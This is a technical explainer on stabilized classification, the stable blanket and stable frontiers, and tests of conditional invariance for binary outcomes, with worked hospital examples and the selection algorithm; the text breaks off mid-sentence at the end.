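The more general of the two conditions requires every possible environment e to have a possible counterpart e′ in which the features in the stable blanket have the same joint distribution as in e. In e′, the forbidden descendants must also provide no information about Y beyond what the permitted features provide.

The other condition is more concrete and implies the general one. It has two parts:

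- For every possible environment, there is another in which all the intervened children of Y are pure noise and every other mechanism is unchanged.
- Any child of Y that lies downstream of an intervened child is itself an intervened child.

In the hospital example, each environment's counterpart is the same hospital with a broken rapid test. The five-feature graph also meets the graphical requirement. Referral is downstream of the rapid test but isn't a child of the disease, so it becomes noise when the rapid test does.

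The theorem follows quickly. Take any predictor f and any environment e, and consider the counterpart e′. There the forbidden descendants are useless, so the best prediction from all the features is the one that f_SB makes, and f can't beat it. The loss of f_SB is the same in e and e′, because the stable blanket's features and their relationship to Y are the same in both. So

worst-case loss of f ≥ R_e′(f) ≥ R_e′(f_SB) = R_e(f_SB).

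This holds for every e, including environments where f_SB does as badly as it ever does.

The strong interventions only have to be possible. They can be rare, and the analyst need not have seen one. Kühne and colleagues also prove a version in which the environments approach the required counterpart without reaching it, which can happen in some linear models.

They consider the concrete condition plausible for a health outcome whose changeable effects are sensor readings and patients' questionnaire answers, provided that manipulating one does not affect the others. It is less plausible when interventions are bounded. For example, if a sensor can drift by at most a few percent, its readings are informative in every environment.

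In the three-feature example, suppose we know that the rapid test will always be right at least 75% of the time. A classifier can then use all three features and treat the rapid test as exactly 75% accurate. Its loss is 0.312 if the test is that poor, and lower if the test is better. The stable blanket, {1,2}, has a worst-case loss of 0.374, so it is no longer worst-case optimal. If the guaranteed accuracy is only 60%, the same approach has a worst-case loss of 0.364, so its advantage shrinks as the guarantee weakens.

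### A fair coin that the stable blanket cannot predict

The graphical requirement is necessary as well. Kühne and colleagues show this with an outcome Y that is a fair coin flip and two features. In medical terms, let T be the result of a test and M the mode in which the device runs:

- M is 0 or 1. It can depend on Y, and the way it depends on Y differs between environments.
- If M = 0, T always equals Y.
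- If M = 1, T differs from Y with probability p, where p is less than 1/2.

For example, nurses might choose the mode after looking at the patient's symptoms, and each hospital might have its own habits. The test itself works the same way everywhere.

M is an intervened child of Y, so it is forbidden. T is also forbidden, because it is a child of Y that is downstream of M. Y has no parents. The stable blanket is therefore empty, and its classifier predicts 0.5 for everyone. Its Brier score is (1/2)² = 1/4 in every environment.

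Now consider a classifier that uses both features. If M = 0, it predicts whatever T shows. If M = 1, it predicts 1 − p when T = 1 and p when T = 0. In mode 0 it makes no errors. In mode 1, the test is right with probability 1 − p, and the squared error is then p². It is wrong with probability p, and the squared error is then (1 − p)². The average in mode 1 is

(1 − p)p² + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p).

The classifier's Brier score is this number times the share of cases in mode 1. The score is never more than p(1 − p), which is below 1/4. If p = 0.1, it is at most 0.09 in every environment, compared with 0.25 for the stable blanket.

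The classifier succeeds even though the set {T, M} is not invariant. Let p = 0.1, and suppose one hospital uses mode 1 for 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. A positive result in mode 1 then means a 99% chance of disease. If another hospital does the reverse, the same result means a 50% chance. The classifier predicts 0.9 at both hospitals, so it is miscalibrated at both. But the test's error rate in mode 1 is 10% for both the sick and the healthy, which limits the loss in performance.

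Turning M into pure noise would not help the stable blanket here, because T would still vary with Y. The strong interventions in the theorem work by making the forbidden features useless, and they can't do that to a child of Y whose own mechanism never changes.

For numerical outcomes and squared error, Kühne and colleagues prove that every graph that violates the requirement has a model in which pure-noise interventions are possible and some other predictor still beats the stable blanket in every environment. But every graph also has models in which the stable blanket is worst-case optimal, for instance when the parents determine Y completely. So if a graph violates the requirement, the graph alone isn't enough to determine whether the stable blanket is optimal for a particular problem.

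### Feedback loops and hidden common causes

So far the graph has contained no loops, and no unmeasured variable has affected more than one measured variable. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026) drops both restrictions.

Loops, such as price and supply affecting each other, cause less trouble. Xiang treats all the variables in a loop as a single unit. If a loop contains a child of Y and there is an intervention on any variable in the loop, the stable blanket excludes the whole loop and everything downstream of it. If Y is part of a loop, the stable blanket includes all the other members, even those with no direct link to Y. The stable blanket is still unique as long as nothing intervenes on Y's loop and there are no hidden variables.

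Hidden common causes change which features are informative. Suppose the laboratory runs a control sample from a healthy donor alongside each patient's blood test. The patient's disease has no effect on the control. But a contaminated chemical can turn both samples positive, so a positive control makes the patient's positive result weaker evidence of the disease. The control is therefore informative about the disease, although it is not a parent or child of Y, or a parent of a child of Y.

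A double-headed arrow, as in control ↔ blood test, stands for a hidden common cause. In graphs with such arrows, the Markov blanket contains:

- the features linked to Y by an unbroken chain of double-headed arrows
- the children of Y, and all features linked to them by such chains
- the parents of Y and of all these features

Chains of this kind can also carry information about the environment. Suppose the two hospitals use different control samples. The path is then E → control ↔ blood test ← disease, and both features on it are colliders. A classifier that uses both features opens the path. Dropping either one closes it, so we have to choose between them.

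### Stable frontiers

Xiang's replacement for the stable blanket is the "stable frontier". Kühne and colleagues restate the construction in three steps:

1. Find every path from the environment to Y that the Markov blanket leaves open. On each of them, choose at least one collider to remove. The chosen feature must have no arrow to either of its neighbours on the path, and it must not be a direct or indirect cause of Y.
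2. Remove the chosen features and all their descendants.
3. Take the Markov blanket of Y in the graph that remains.

The conditions in step 1 ensure that no cause of Y is removed. In some graphs, a path has no such collider, so no subset blocks every path. Without hidden variables, the only paths left open go directly from the environment to an intervened child of Y, so there is no choice to make and the result is the ordinary stable blanket.

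Every stable frontier is invariant. Kühne and colleagues also extend their main lemma to stable frontiers, showing that in every environment, the predictor built on the frontier does at least as well as any predictor that uses only the features kept in step 2. But those features depend on the choices made in step 1, and the lemma doesn't cover comparisons between frontiers.

In the control sample example, dropping the control and keeping the blood test is clearly better than the reverse, because the control is uninformative by itself. In other graphs, neither frontier contains the other. Xiang gives an example with eight features and the path E → X2 ↔ X3 ↔ X4 ← Y, where removing X2 gives the frontier {1,3,4,5,8} and removing X4 gives {1,5,6,7}.

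Xiang calls the frontier the stable blanket only if every choice leads to the same frontier. This happens if there are no such paths. It also happens if, whenever a path has two colliders to choose from, another path has only one, which is an ancestor of both. The procedure must then remove that ancestor, which also removes both colliders because they are its descendants.

As a rule of thumb, Xiang suggests removing only one collider per path, the one farthest from Y, because this tends to keep more features. It doesn't always give the better predictor. Kühne and colleagues show this with a numerical outcome Y and three features:

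- X1 = aY + noise, where a is a positive coefficient
- X2 = a shift that depends on the environment + noise
- X3 = X2 + noise

All noise terms, including Y itself, have variance 1. One hidden cause makes the noise terms of X1 and X2 correlate, and another makes Y correlate with the noise in X3. Both correlations are 1/2.

The path to block is E → X2 ↔ X1 ← Y. Removing X2 also removes its descendant X3 and leaves {1}. This frontier has a mean squared error of 1/(1 + a²), so it predicts well if Y has a strong effect on X1. Removing X1 instead leaves {2,3}. The difference X3 − X2 is the noise in X3, which has a correlation of 1/2 with Y, so the error is 3/4 for any a.

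If a = 2, the errors are 0.20 for {1} and 0.75 for {2,3}. If a = 1/2, they are 0.80 and 0.75, so {2,3} is better. The two sets are equally good when a is about 0.58. The graph is the same in all these cases, so knowing it perfectly isn't enough to choose between the sets. Using all three features doesn't solve the problem, because X1 and X2 together open the path, although an invariant function that isn't based on a subset can use both frontiers.

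Someone with data from several environments can choose between the two sets without knowing a. Both sets pass a test of invariance, so they can compare the sets' prediction errors on the data to see which is better.

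## How can invariance be tested when the outcome is yes or no?

For a subset S of the features, the null hypothesis is Y ⫫ E | X_S, meaning that the environment E adds no information about the outcome Y once we know the features in S. Kühne and colleagues describe four tests of this hypothesis for yes-or-no outcomes. Each test produces a p-value, and stabilized classification keeps S if the p-value is at least the invariance level, α_inv. Two of the four tests can miss a broken measuring device no matter how much data the analyst collects.

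### What is different about a yes-or-no outcome

Invariance is in one respect easier to test when the outcome is yes or no, because the average of such an outcome determines its whole distribution. A numerical outcome, by contrast, can become more spread out while its average stays the same, so a test that compares averages may miss the change.

When the outcome is yes or no, a test that compares residual variance across environments can wrongly reject an invariant set of features. An outcome that is "yes" with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the residual variance depends on the features even if the predicted probabilities are correct. Suppose the probability of disease is 0.5 when X = 0 and 0.9 when X = 1, in every environment. Then {X} is invariant, and the residual variance is 0.25 when X = 0 and 0.09 when X = 1. In an environment where 80% of patients have X = 0, the overall residual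 variance is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.218. Where only 20% have X = 0, it is 0.122. The test would reject {X}, although the environments differ only in their mix of patients.

This rules out the approach that Heinze-Deml and colleagues found most robust for numerical outcomes, which compares the whole distribution of the residuals between environments. It fails in the three-feature example even though the residual variances given X1 happen to be equal. The correct predictions are 0.8 for exposed patients and 0.2 for the others, so the residual is positive for every patient with the disease and negative for every patient without it. As a result, 38% of the residuals are positive in hospital A and 62% in hospital B. With enough data, the test rejects {1}, the true parent of Y, only because the disease is more common in hospital B.

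Comparing Brier scores between environments fails for the same reason, because a perfect classifier's score equals the residual variance.

### Comparing the average residual

The simplest remedy is to compare only the averages of the residuals. Kühne and colleagues call this the invariant residual distribution test, after the numerical version, although it no longer looks at the whole distribution. It has three steps:

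1. Fit a classifier f̂ to the pooled data, using the features in S but not the environment.
2. Compute the residual R = Y − f̂(X_S) for every case.
3. Compare the average residuals of the environments with a one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA).

With k environments, n_e cases in environment e and n cases in total, the ANOVA statistic is

F = [Σ_e n_e (R̄_e − R̄)² / (k − 1)] / [Σ_e Σ_i (R_ei − R̄_e)² / (n − k)],

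where R̄_e is the average residual in environment e and R̄ is the overall average. The numerator measures how far the environments' averages lie apart, and the denominator measures the scatter within environments. A large F gives a small p-value.

For the empty set in the three-feature example, the classifier predicts 0.5 for everyone, so the average residual is −0.12 in A and +0.12 in B. For {1}, the average residual is zero in both.

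The test relies on f̂ being accurate, but many learning methods pull predictions towards the middle to avoid overfitting. Suppose f̂ predicts 0.75 for exposed patients and 0.25 for unexposed patients, when the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The average residual is then +0.05 for exposed patients and −0.05 for unexposed patients. Because B has more exposed patients, the average residual is −0.02 in A and +0.02 in B. With 1,000 patients from each hospital, the test would reject {1} about 60% of the time instead of 5%.

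With two environments, this ANOVA is equivalent to testing whether the residuals are correlated with the environment label. In *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types*, Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2023) tried that correlation test on simulated numerical outcomes, using a regression that shrinks its coefficients. With 300 observations per dataset, the test rejected an invariant set significantly more often than it should.

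### Correcting for what the features reveal about the environment

Kook and colleagues avoid most of this problem with a test called TRAM-GCM. "TRAM" stands for transformation models, a family of regression models that includes logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes. "GCM" stands for the generalised covariance measure, which Shah and Peters (2018) introduced in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. The test adds a second model, which predicts the environment. With two environments, coded E = 0 and E = 1, the steps are:

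1. Fit a model of Y given the features in S and compute the residuals R_i.
2. Fit a model of E given the same features and compute the residuals ξ_i, the actual label minus the predicted probability that E = 1.
3. Multiply the two residuals for each case, L_i = R_i ξ_i.
4. Compute T = √n × (average of the L_i) / (standard deviation of the L_i) and compare it with a standard normal distribution.

With more environments, the analyst codes all but one of them as separate 0/1 variables and combines the results into a chi-squared statistic.

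If S is invariant, the two residuals are uncorrelated on average, so T should be close to zero. Kook and colleagues illustrate this with 500 simulated cases in which one feature is a cause of Y and the other is a child of Y that has been intervened on. A logistic regression on both features predicts better than one on the cause alone, but the two residuals are uncorrelated only when the regression uses the cause alone.

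The second model makes the test less sensitive to errors in the first. In the example with shrunken predictions of 0.75 and 0.25, 70% of exposed patients and 30% of the others come from B. If the environment model predicts these shares correctly, ξ averages zero in both groups, so multiplying by it removes the bias from the disease model. If the environment model is shrunken too, and predicts 65% and 35%, the remaining bias in the average of the L_i is the product of the two models' errors, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, compared with 0.01 without the second model. With 1,000 patients from each hospital, the test then wrongly rejects {1} about 9% of the time, instead of 60%.

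Kook and colleagues prove that the type I error rate approaches the chosen level as the sample grows, provided that the product of the two models' mean squared errors falls faster than 1/n. If a logistic regression describes Y correctly, its mean squared error falls at about 1/n, so the environment model's error only needs to approach zero, however slowly.

The theorem assumes that the model of Y has the right form for the subset being tested. This is a stronger requirement for stabilized classification than for ICP, because the test should accept the stable blanket as well as the true parents. A logistic model that is correct for one set of features is generally not correct for another. For instance, dropping a feature from a correct logistic regression usually leaves a relationship that is no longer logistic.

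More flexible models avoid this problem. In their experiment, Kühne and colleagues use random forests, which average many decision trees, for both steps. Kook and colleagues also tried the test with forests on simulated survival times. Its error rate was acceptable, but their theorem doesn't cover that version.

TRAM-GCM also needs some overlap between environments, as does every test of invariance. If every exposed patient came from B and every unexposed patient from A, the exposure would determine the hospital and every ξ would be zero, because no patients with the same exposure would come from different hospitals.

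### Testing whether the environment helps prediction

The other two tests compare the performance of classifiers. If S is invariant, adding the environment as an input to a classifier that uses the features in S does not improve its predictions.

The target-prediction test measures this gain with the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, with ties counting half. In the version that Kühne and colleagues describe, the analyst trains one classifier on the features in S and the environment label, and a second on the same inputs with the environment labels randomly shuffled among the cases. DeLong's test (1988), which compares two AUCs measured on the same cases, gives the p-value. The target-prediction test rejects S if shuffling lowers the AUC significantly.

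In *Identifying the Causes of Pyrocumulonimbus (PyroCb)*, a study of storm clouds created by wildfires, Díaz Salas-Porras, Tazi and colleagues (2022) left the environment out of the second classifier instead of shuffling it. Shuffling gives both classifiers the same number of inputs, so any overfitting from the extra input affects both. Either way, the AUCs should come from cases the classifiers weren't trained on.

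The AUC can understate differences between environments because it depends only on how the classifier ranks cases. Suppose half of the patients in two hospitals test positive. A positive result means a 90% chance of disease in one hospital and 95% in the other, and a negative result means 10% in both. A positive result is therefore wrong half as often in the second hospital. But the classifier ranks patients who test positive above the rest with or without the hospital as a feature, so adding that feature raises the AUC only from 0.913 to 0.919. Detecting such a small increase takes a lot of data.

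The environment-prediction test checks whether the outcome Y helps predict the environment once the features in S are known. Conditional independence is symmetric, so if Y does help, the environment also helps predict Y given those features, and S is not invariant. The analyst trains one classifier to predict the environment from Y and the features in S, and another from shuffled values of Y and the same features. A paired t-test compares their cross-entropy losses case by case. The test rejects S as invariant if the loss is significantly lower with the real values of Y.

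In the three-feature example, guessing a patient's hospital without information gives a loss of 0.693 nats. Knowing whether the patient has the disease reduces the loss to 0.664, so the empty set is not invariant. Knowing the exposure gives a loss of 0.611, and adding the disease leaves it at 0.611, as expected for the invariant set {1}.

With exact probabilities, this reduction in loss is zero only if S is invariant. It also equals the reduction in cross-entropy from adding the environment to the predictors of Y. So a prediction-based test with a flexible enough classifier can in principle detect any kind of non-invariance, given enough data.

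The drawback of the environment-prediction test is its lower power to detect simple differences. With 200 patients from each hospital, it would reject the empty set only about 70–80% of the time, depending on whether the t-test is one-sided or two-sided, even if the classifier used the exact probabilities. The standard comparison of two proportions almost always detects the difference at that sample size.

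### When the average residuals cancel

For example, a test result X might be positive for half of the patients at each of two hospitals. At the first hospital, the probability of disease is 0.3 after a negative result and 0.7 after a positive one. At the second, the testing device is broken, and the probability is 0.5 after either result.

A classifier fitted to equal amounts of data from both hospitals predicts 0.4 after a negative result and 0.6 after a positive one. At the first hospital, the average residual is −0.1 for negative results and +0.1 for positive ones, so the overall average is zero. At the second, the signs are reversed and the overall average is again zero. The residual-mean test therefore detects no difference between the hospitals.

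TRAM-GCM has the same problem. If the model of Y is exact, the average of the products L_i depends only on the average residual in each environment, so adding the second model changes nothing here. Kook and colleagues prove only that invariance implies zero covariance between the two residuals, and this example shows why the reverse doesn't hold.

The averages cancel whenever the environments have the same rate of disease and the same distribution of the features in S, and differ only in how those features relate to the disease. An exact match is a coincidence, but a near match is enough to hide the difference in a finite sample.

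This also happens in a variant of the three-feature example where exposure is equally common in both hospitals and only the rapid test differs. This version is symmetric between "yes" and "no", so the average residual is zero in both hospitals for all eight subsets. Even with unlimited data and exact models, the two residual-based tests would have no power to reject {1,2,3}. Stabilized classification would then favour the all-feature classifier, which relies on the rapid test.

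The table shows what the tests measure with unlimited data and exact models. The second column of numbers is the AUC for predicting the disease, without and with the hospital as an input. The third is the loss for predicting the hospital, without and with the disease as an input.

| Subset | Invariant? | Average residual in A, B | AUC for disease | Loss for hospital (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
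| ∅, original example | no | −0.12, +0.12 | 0.500 → 0.620 | 0.693 → 0.664 |
| {1}, original example | yes | 0, 0 | 0.800 → 0.800 | 0.611 → 0.611 |
| {3}, original example | no | −0.04, +0.04 | 0.900 → 0.926 | 0.675 → 0.650 |
| {3}, only the rapid test differs | no | 0, 0 | 0.900 → 0.925 | 0.693 → 0.679 |

In the last row, both prediction-based tests detect the difference that the residuals don't show. They can do so only if the classifier lets a feature's effect depend on the environment. A logistic regression that only adds the effects of the rapid test and the hospital would give the hospital no weight, and the AUC would stay at 0.900.

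The weighted generalised covariance measure (Scheidegger, Hörrmann and Bühlmann, 2022) modifies the covariance test so that positive and negative parts no longer cancel. It multiplies each product L_i by a weight that depends on the features in S. In the example with the broken device, a weight of +1 for positive results and −1 for negative ones gives every part the same sign. With 100 patients from each hospital, the weighted test would detect the difference more than 80% of the time.

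The analyst doesn't usually know the right weights. They can try several fixed weight functions and correct for the number tried, or learn the weights from one part of the data and run the test on the rest, which leaves fewer cases for the test. If the unweighted covariance is already far from zero, either approach can have less power than an unweighted test.

For yes-or-no outcomes, weighting the covariance can detect any failure of invariance. If S is not invariant, the probability of "yes" at some feature values differs between environments that both contain such cases. The covariance at those values is not zero, so some choice of weights will reveal the difference. With a numerical outcome, the environments could still differ in the spread of Y, which no weighting of this covariance can detect.

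Kook and colleagues offer a Wald test as another alternative. It fits a logistic regression on the features in S, the environment, and the products of the environment with each feature, then tests whether all the coefficients involving the environment are zero. The products allow a feature's effect to differ between environments, so this test also detects the broken device. But the test depends heavily on the logistic form being right. In a simulation with a numerical outcome and a curved effect, the Wald test rejected an invariant set too often, while TRAM-GCM with a model flexible enough for the curve did not.

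### Why no test is safe for every distribution

These tests need some assumptions to be useful. Shah and Peters proved that when a feature in S is continuous, any conditional independence test that rejects with probability at most 5% under every distribution satisfying the null hypothesis also rejects with probability at most 5% under every distribution violating it. Such a test is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time. This is true at any sample size, and Kook and colleagues note that it is also true when the environments are discrete groups.

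Suppose S consists of one continuous blood measurement, and the probability of disease given that measurement differs between two hospitals, so S is not invariant. If we change the measurement's digits from the twentieth decimal place onwards to encode the patient's hospital, the data look almost the same, but anyone who knows the exact measurement also knows the hospital. The hospital then adds no information about the disease, so the null hypothesis of invariance is true.

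A test that is valid for all distributions may reject the altered version at most 5% of the time. If it can't distinguish the two versions, it also rejects the original at most 5% of the time. A test could in principle use the twentieth decimal place, but for any given test, one can hide the code in decimal places far enough out that the result hardly changes.

Nobody expects real blood measurements to behave like this. A useful test has to rule such cases out by assuming that the probability of disease changes in a reasonably regular way with the features. In TRAM-GCM, this assumption is the condition on the two models' errors. The altered distribution violates that condition because no learning method could predict the hospital from the twentieth decimal place with a realistic amount of data.

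The theorem doesn't apply if the features take only a few values. In the three-feature example, features 1 and 2 have four combinations of values, and the analyst can compare the hospitals within each. But 20 yes-or-no features have over a million combinations, most of them with no patients, so the analyst has to rely on a model again.

The choice of test therefore depends on which assumptions the analyst trusts. If a logistic model is credible, the Wald test takes full advantage of it. If the relationships are smooth but of unknown form, TRAM-GCM with flexible models is safer, and the weighted version or a prediction-based test can guard against cancellation. An analyst can also run two tests with different weaknesses and reject S if either p-value is below half the chosen level. If both tests are valid, this keeps the overall type I error rate within that level, but each test loses some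 power.

### How the tests compare on binary data

Kook and colleagues compared several of these tests on simulated yes-or-no outcomes. They generated 100 random causal graphs, in which Y had at most three ancestors and two descendants among the features, and drew 20 datasets from each. Sample sizes ranged from 100 to 3,000. They ran ICP with four tests: TRAM-GCM with logistic regression, the Wald test, the generalised covariance measure with random forests, and a target-prediction test that compared logistic regressions with and without the environment.

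With every test, ICP named a false cause in no more than 5% of datasets. The Wald test came closest to recovering the full set of parents, and the other three performed about equally well. The similarity between TRAM-GCM and the generalised covariance measure is unsurprising because, for a yes-or-no outcome, both multiply the same kinds of residuals and differ only in the models that produce them. When Kook and colleagues repeated the simulation with a slightly wrong model, assuming a normal curve where the data followed a logistic one, their two tests lost a little power.

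The Wald test may look better in these results than it would on real data, because Y followed a logistic model in the main simulation. The environments also differed only in the average levels of the features. None weakened the link between a feature and the outcome, as a broken device does, so the comparison provides little evidence about cancellation.

In one case study of about 9,000 critically ill hospital patients, ICP reported age and cancer as causes whether it used TRAM-GCM or the Wald test. The outcome was survival time, and the environment was the number of other illnesses. But Kook and colleagues also report that when they tried their method on roughly ten real datasets, often either every subset of features passed or none did, depending on the choice of environment.

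The simulation also evaluates the tests by how well they work for ICP, which is less affected by wrongly accepted subsets than stabilized classification is. The results don't include how often each test accepts a subset that predicts well but isn't invariant, which would be more relevant for stabilized classification. Kühne and colleagues don't compare their four tests, and use only TRAM-GCM in their experiment.

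## How does the procedure work, step by step?

Besides an invariance test, stabilized classification needs a type of classifier, the two levels α_inv and α_pred, and a number B of bootstrap samples. A bootstrap sample is an imitation dataset of the same size as the original, which the computer draws from the original cases with replacement. In the version that Kühne and colleagues published, the procedure runs as follows:

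```
input: cases (features x, outcome y, environment e), α_inv, α_pred, B

optional: screen the features to reduce their number

for every subset S of the features:
    p(S) = p-value of the invariance test for S
accepted = all S with p(S) ≥ α_inv

for every S in accepted:
    fit a classifier f_S to the pooled data, using only the features in S
    score(S) = −(average cross-entropy of f_S)

best = the S in accepted with the highest score
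for b = 1, ..., B:
    score_b = score of best on bootstrap sample b
cutoff = α_pred-quantile of score_1, ..., score_B

kept = all S in accepted with score(S) ≥ cutoff
output: the average of f_S(x) over all S in kept
```

The score is the cross-entropy with its sign reversed, so higher is better. If f_S gives case i the probability p_i of a "yes", then

score(S) = (1/n) Σ_i [y_i ln p_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − p_i)].

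The cut-off depends only on the best subset. That subset's score would have been slightly different with other patients, and the procedure uses bootstrap samples to estimate by how much. With α_pred = 0.05, the best subset scores below the cut-off in only 5% of the bootstrap samples. The procedure also keeps the other subsets that reach the cut-off, because they may be just as good.

The final classifier is f(x) = Σ_S ω_S f_S(x), where the weight ω_S is 1 divided by the number of kept subsets if S was kept, and 0 otherwise.

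### A run on the three-feature example

Suppose each hospital contributes 500 patients and both levels are 0.05. The p-values below are illustrative, but typical of a test that compares the hospitals within each combination of feature values. The scores are the long-run values from the first section, with the sign reversed.

| Subset | Illustrative p-value | Accepted? | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
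| ∅ | < 0.001 | no | | |
| {1} | 0.62 | yes | −0.500 | no |
| {2} | < 0.001 | no | | |
| {3} | < 0.001 | no | | |
| {1,2} | 0.35 | yes | −0.374 | yes |
| {1,3} | < 0.001 | no | | |
| {2,3} | < 0.001 | no | | |
| {1,2,3} | 0.008 | no | | |

Only {1} and {1,2} get a classifier, and {1,2} has the better score. The {1,2} classifier's losses on individual patients have a standard deviation of 0.58, so its average loss over 1,000 patients has a standard error of about 0.018. The 5% quantile of the bootstrap scores is therefore about −0.404. {1} scores well below that, so {1,2} gets a weight of 1. The output is a probability of 0.94 for exposed patients with a positive blood test, 0.06 for unexposed patients with a negative one, and 0.5 for everyone else.

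{1,2,3} would have had by far the best score, but the procedure never computes it.

This depends on the invariance test. TRAM-GCM would perform badly here, even with exact models. Among patients with the same exposure, disease is more likely at hospital B than at A after a negative rapid test, but less likely after a positive one. These differences nearly cancel, as they did with the broken testing device, so TRAM-GCM would accept {1,3} and {1,2,3} about 95% of the time. The best subset would then be {1,2,3}, with a cut-off of about −0.22, and the procedure would drop {1,2}.

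If the locker number is added back as feature 4, {1,2,4} also passes. Its score might be −0.378, which is slightly worse than that of {1,2} because its classifier has fitted some noise, but still above the cut-off. The two subsets each get a weight of ½, so if their classifiers give a patient probabilities of 0.94 and 0.92, the ensemble predicts the average, 0.93.

### Why average with equal weights?

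If data were unlimited, the test made no mistakes and faithfulness held, every kept subset would make the same predictions as the stable blanket, so averaging the predictions would make no difference. Averaging is meant to help with finite samples, where tests make mistakes.

Averaging the classifiers' probabilities also guarantees that the loss of the averaged prediction is never greater than the average of their losses, because the negative logarithm is a convex function. For example, if two classifiers give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to something that then happens, their losses are 0.105 and 0.693, which average 0.399. The averaged prediction, 0.7, has a loss of 0.357. The guarantee holds for every patient, so the ensemble does at least as well as its members do on average in any environment, including one with a broken rapid test, though it can still do worse than its best member.

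Other averaging methods, such as Bayesian model averaging, give more weight to models that fit the data better. That would be risky here, because a wrongly accepted unstable subset would often get the largest weight.

### Scoring on cases the classifier has not seen

Kühne and colleagues compute the score "on the training data" in their algorithm but specify out-of-sample cross-entropy in their main text. The two versions hardly differ for a logistic regression with a handful of features and plenty of patients, but only the out-of-sample version makes sense for a flexible classifier such as a random forest.

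A forest can nearly memorise the cases it was trained on, and extra features make this easier. If every patient has a different locker number, a forest that uses it can tell almost all of them apart. If we scored forests on their own training data, the {1,2,4} forest, which uses the locker number, would look much better than the {1,2} forest. Its score would set a cut-off that {1,2} couldn't reach, even though the locker number is unrelated to the disease.

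Out-of-bag predictions avoid this without a separate test set. Each tree in a forest trains on its own bootstrap sample, which leaves out about 37% of the patients. To score a patient, one averages the predictions of only the trees that didn't train on that patient. Kühne and colleagues use out-of-bag predictions in their experiment. With other classifiers, one can use cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the rest.

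A forest sometimes assigns a probability of exactly zero to the observed outcome, which makes the cross-entropy infinite, so an implementation has to keep predictions slightly away from 0 and 1. For the bootstrap scores, the published algorithm doesn't specify whether to refit the best classifier on each bootstrap sample or resample its existing losses. Resampling the losses takes less computation. It is also safer, because a bootstrap sample contains many patients more than once, so after refitting, one copy of a patient may be in a tree's training data while another counts as unseen. That inflates the scores, and the cut-off can end up above the best subset's own score, leaving nothing to average.

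### What changed from regression to classification

Kühne and colleagues kept the structure of stabilized regression and replaced the parts that assume a numerical outcome.

| Part | Stabilized regression | Stabilized classification |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | any regression; least squares in the experiments | any classifier; random forests in the experiment |
| Invariance test | Chow test, or a resampling test on scaled residuals | TRAM-GCM or one of three alternatives |
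| Score | negative mean squared error | negative cross-entropy |
| Output | average predicted value | average predicted probability |

The tests had to change because both older ones assume a linear model with normally distributed noise, and a yes-or-no outcome doesn't have noise of this kind. The Chow test checks whether two environments have the same regression coefficients. The resampling test simulates what the residuals would look like if the environments shared one model.

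The order of the steps also differs slightly. Pfister and colleagues fit a regression to every subset and compute both scores before discarding any subsets, whereas the 2026 algorithm fits the final classifiers only for subsets that pass the invariance test. The older algorithm uses the 1 − α_pred quantile, but it takes the quantile of the error instead of the negative error, so the rule is the same.

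### The cost of testing every subset

With d features, there are 2^d subsets to test. Kühne and colleagues had seven features, and testing all 128 subsets took minutes on a desktop processor. Fifteen features would give 32,768 subsets, 256 times as many, so a computation that takes five minutes with seven features would take about 21 hours. Pfister and colleagues put the practical limit for an exhaustive search at about 15 features. Beyond that, they suggest screening the features first, then sampling subsets at random if there are still too many.

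Screening removes features that don't seem to help prediction. One method is to keep the features that correlate most strongly with the outcome. Another is an l1 penalty, which for a yes-or-no outcome means choosing the coefficients β of a logistic regression to minimise

average cross-entropy + λ Σ_j |β_j|.

The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and a larger λ removes more features. In a simulation with 1,000 candidate features, Pfister and colleagues used l1 screening to reduce these to ten, which leaves 1,024 subsets. They recommend screening as heavily as possible without losing a feature that might be relevant.

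Screening can remove stable features that are needed later, because it judges features by how well they predict in the pooled data, where unstable features often look best. In the linear version of the five-feature graph, the rapid test is very precise, and a regression on all five features gives it a weight of 0.57, compared with 0.10 for exposure and 0.08 for the blood test. While the rapid test is available, leaving out the blood test raises the mean squared error only from 0.016 to 0.018, so an l1 penalty may well remove the blood test. Once the invariance test has ruled out the rapid test, however, leaving out the blood test raises the error from 0.083 to 0.160. Losing exposure would be worse still, since no subset of the remaining features is invariant.

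Correlation screening has a different weakness because it looks at one feature at a time. Whether a patient has eaten may be unrelated to the disease, so the screen will probably discard this feature, but the stable blanket needs it if eating distorts the blood test. An analyst who knows that a feature is a cause of the outcome or affects a useful measurement can exempt it from screening.

### Sampling subsets at random

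Pfister and colleagues found that about 1,000 random subsets were often enough in their simulations. They advise choosing the number based on the data, as one would choose the number of trees in a random forest. Limiting the size of the subsets also helped, as did drawing more of them at the size that seems necessary for stability.

A simple calculation shows when 1,000 random subsets might be enough. Suppose a good subset has to contain k particular features and exclude m unstable ones, while the other features don't matter. If the sampling includes each feature with probability ½, a random subset qualifies with probability 2^−(k+m), however many features there are in total. If k + m = 6, about 16 of 1,000 subsets are expected to qualify. If k + m = 10, about one is expected to qualify, and there is a 38% chance that none will. Subsets drawn this way also contain many irrelevant features,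 which add noise to their classifiers, so it makes sense to limit subset size when there are many features.

A size limit makes it harder to draw particular combinations, though. In a study of gene activity in mice, Pfister and colleagues screened thousands of genes down to 50, then drew 5,000 of the roughly 18 million possible subsets of at most six. Even a subset of six has only about a 1 in 15,000 chance of containing a given set of four genes. Such a sparse search can't reliably find one specific stable blanket, but the researchers' aim was to rank genes.

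### Which features matter to the ensemble?

Pfister and colleagues define three importance scores for ranking features:

- The weight score is the total weight of the kept subsets that contain the feature.
- The coefficient score averages the absolute size of the feature's regression coefficient over the kept subsets, after scaling the coefficients to make them comparable.
- The permutation score is the relative increase in the ensemble's error when one shuffles the feature's values among the cases.

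The coefficient score needs a model with coefficients, so it doesn't work with forests. The other two scores apply directly to classification, with cross-entropy as the error in the permutation score. In the three-feature example, shuffling the blood test results raises the loss of the {1,2} classifier from 0.374 to 0.654, which gives a permutation score of 0.75.

One can also compute a score twice, with and without the invariance test, and take the difference. A feature with a large difference predicts well but only in unstable subsets, so it probably belongs to the non-stable blanket. For the example with the locker number, the weight scores are:

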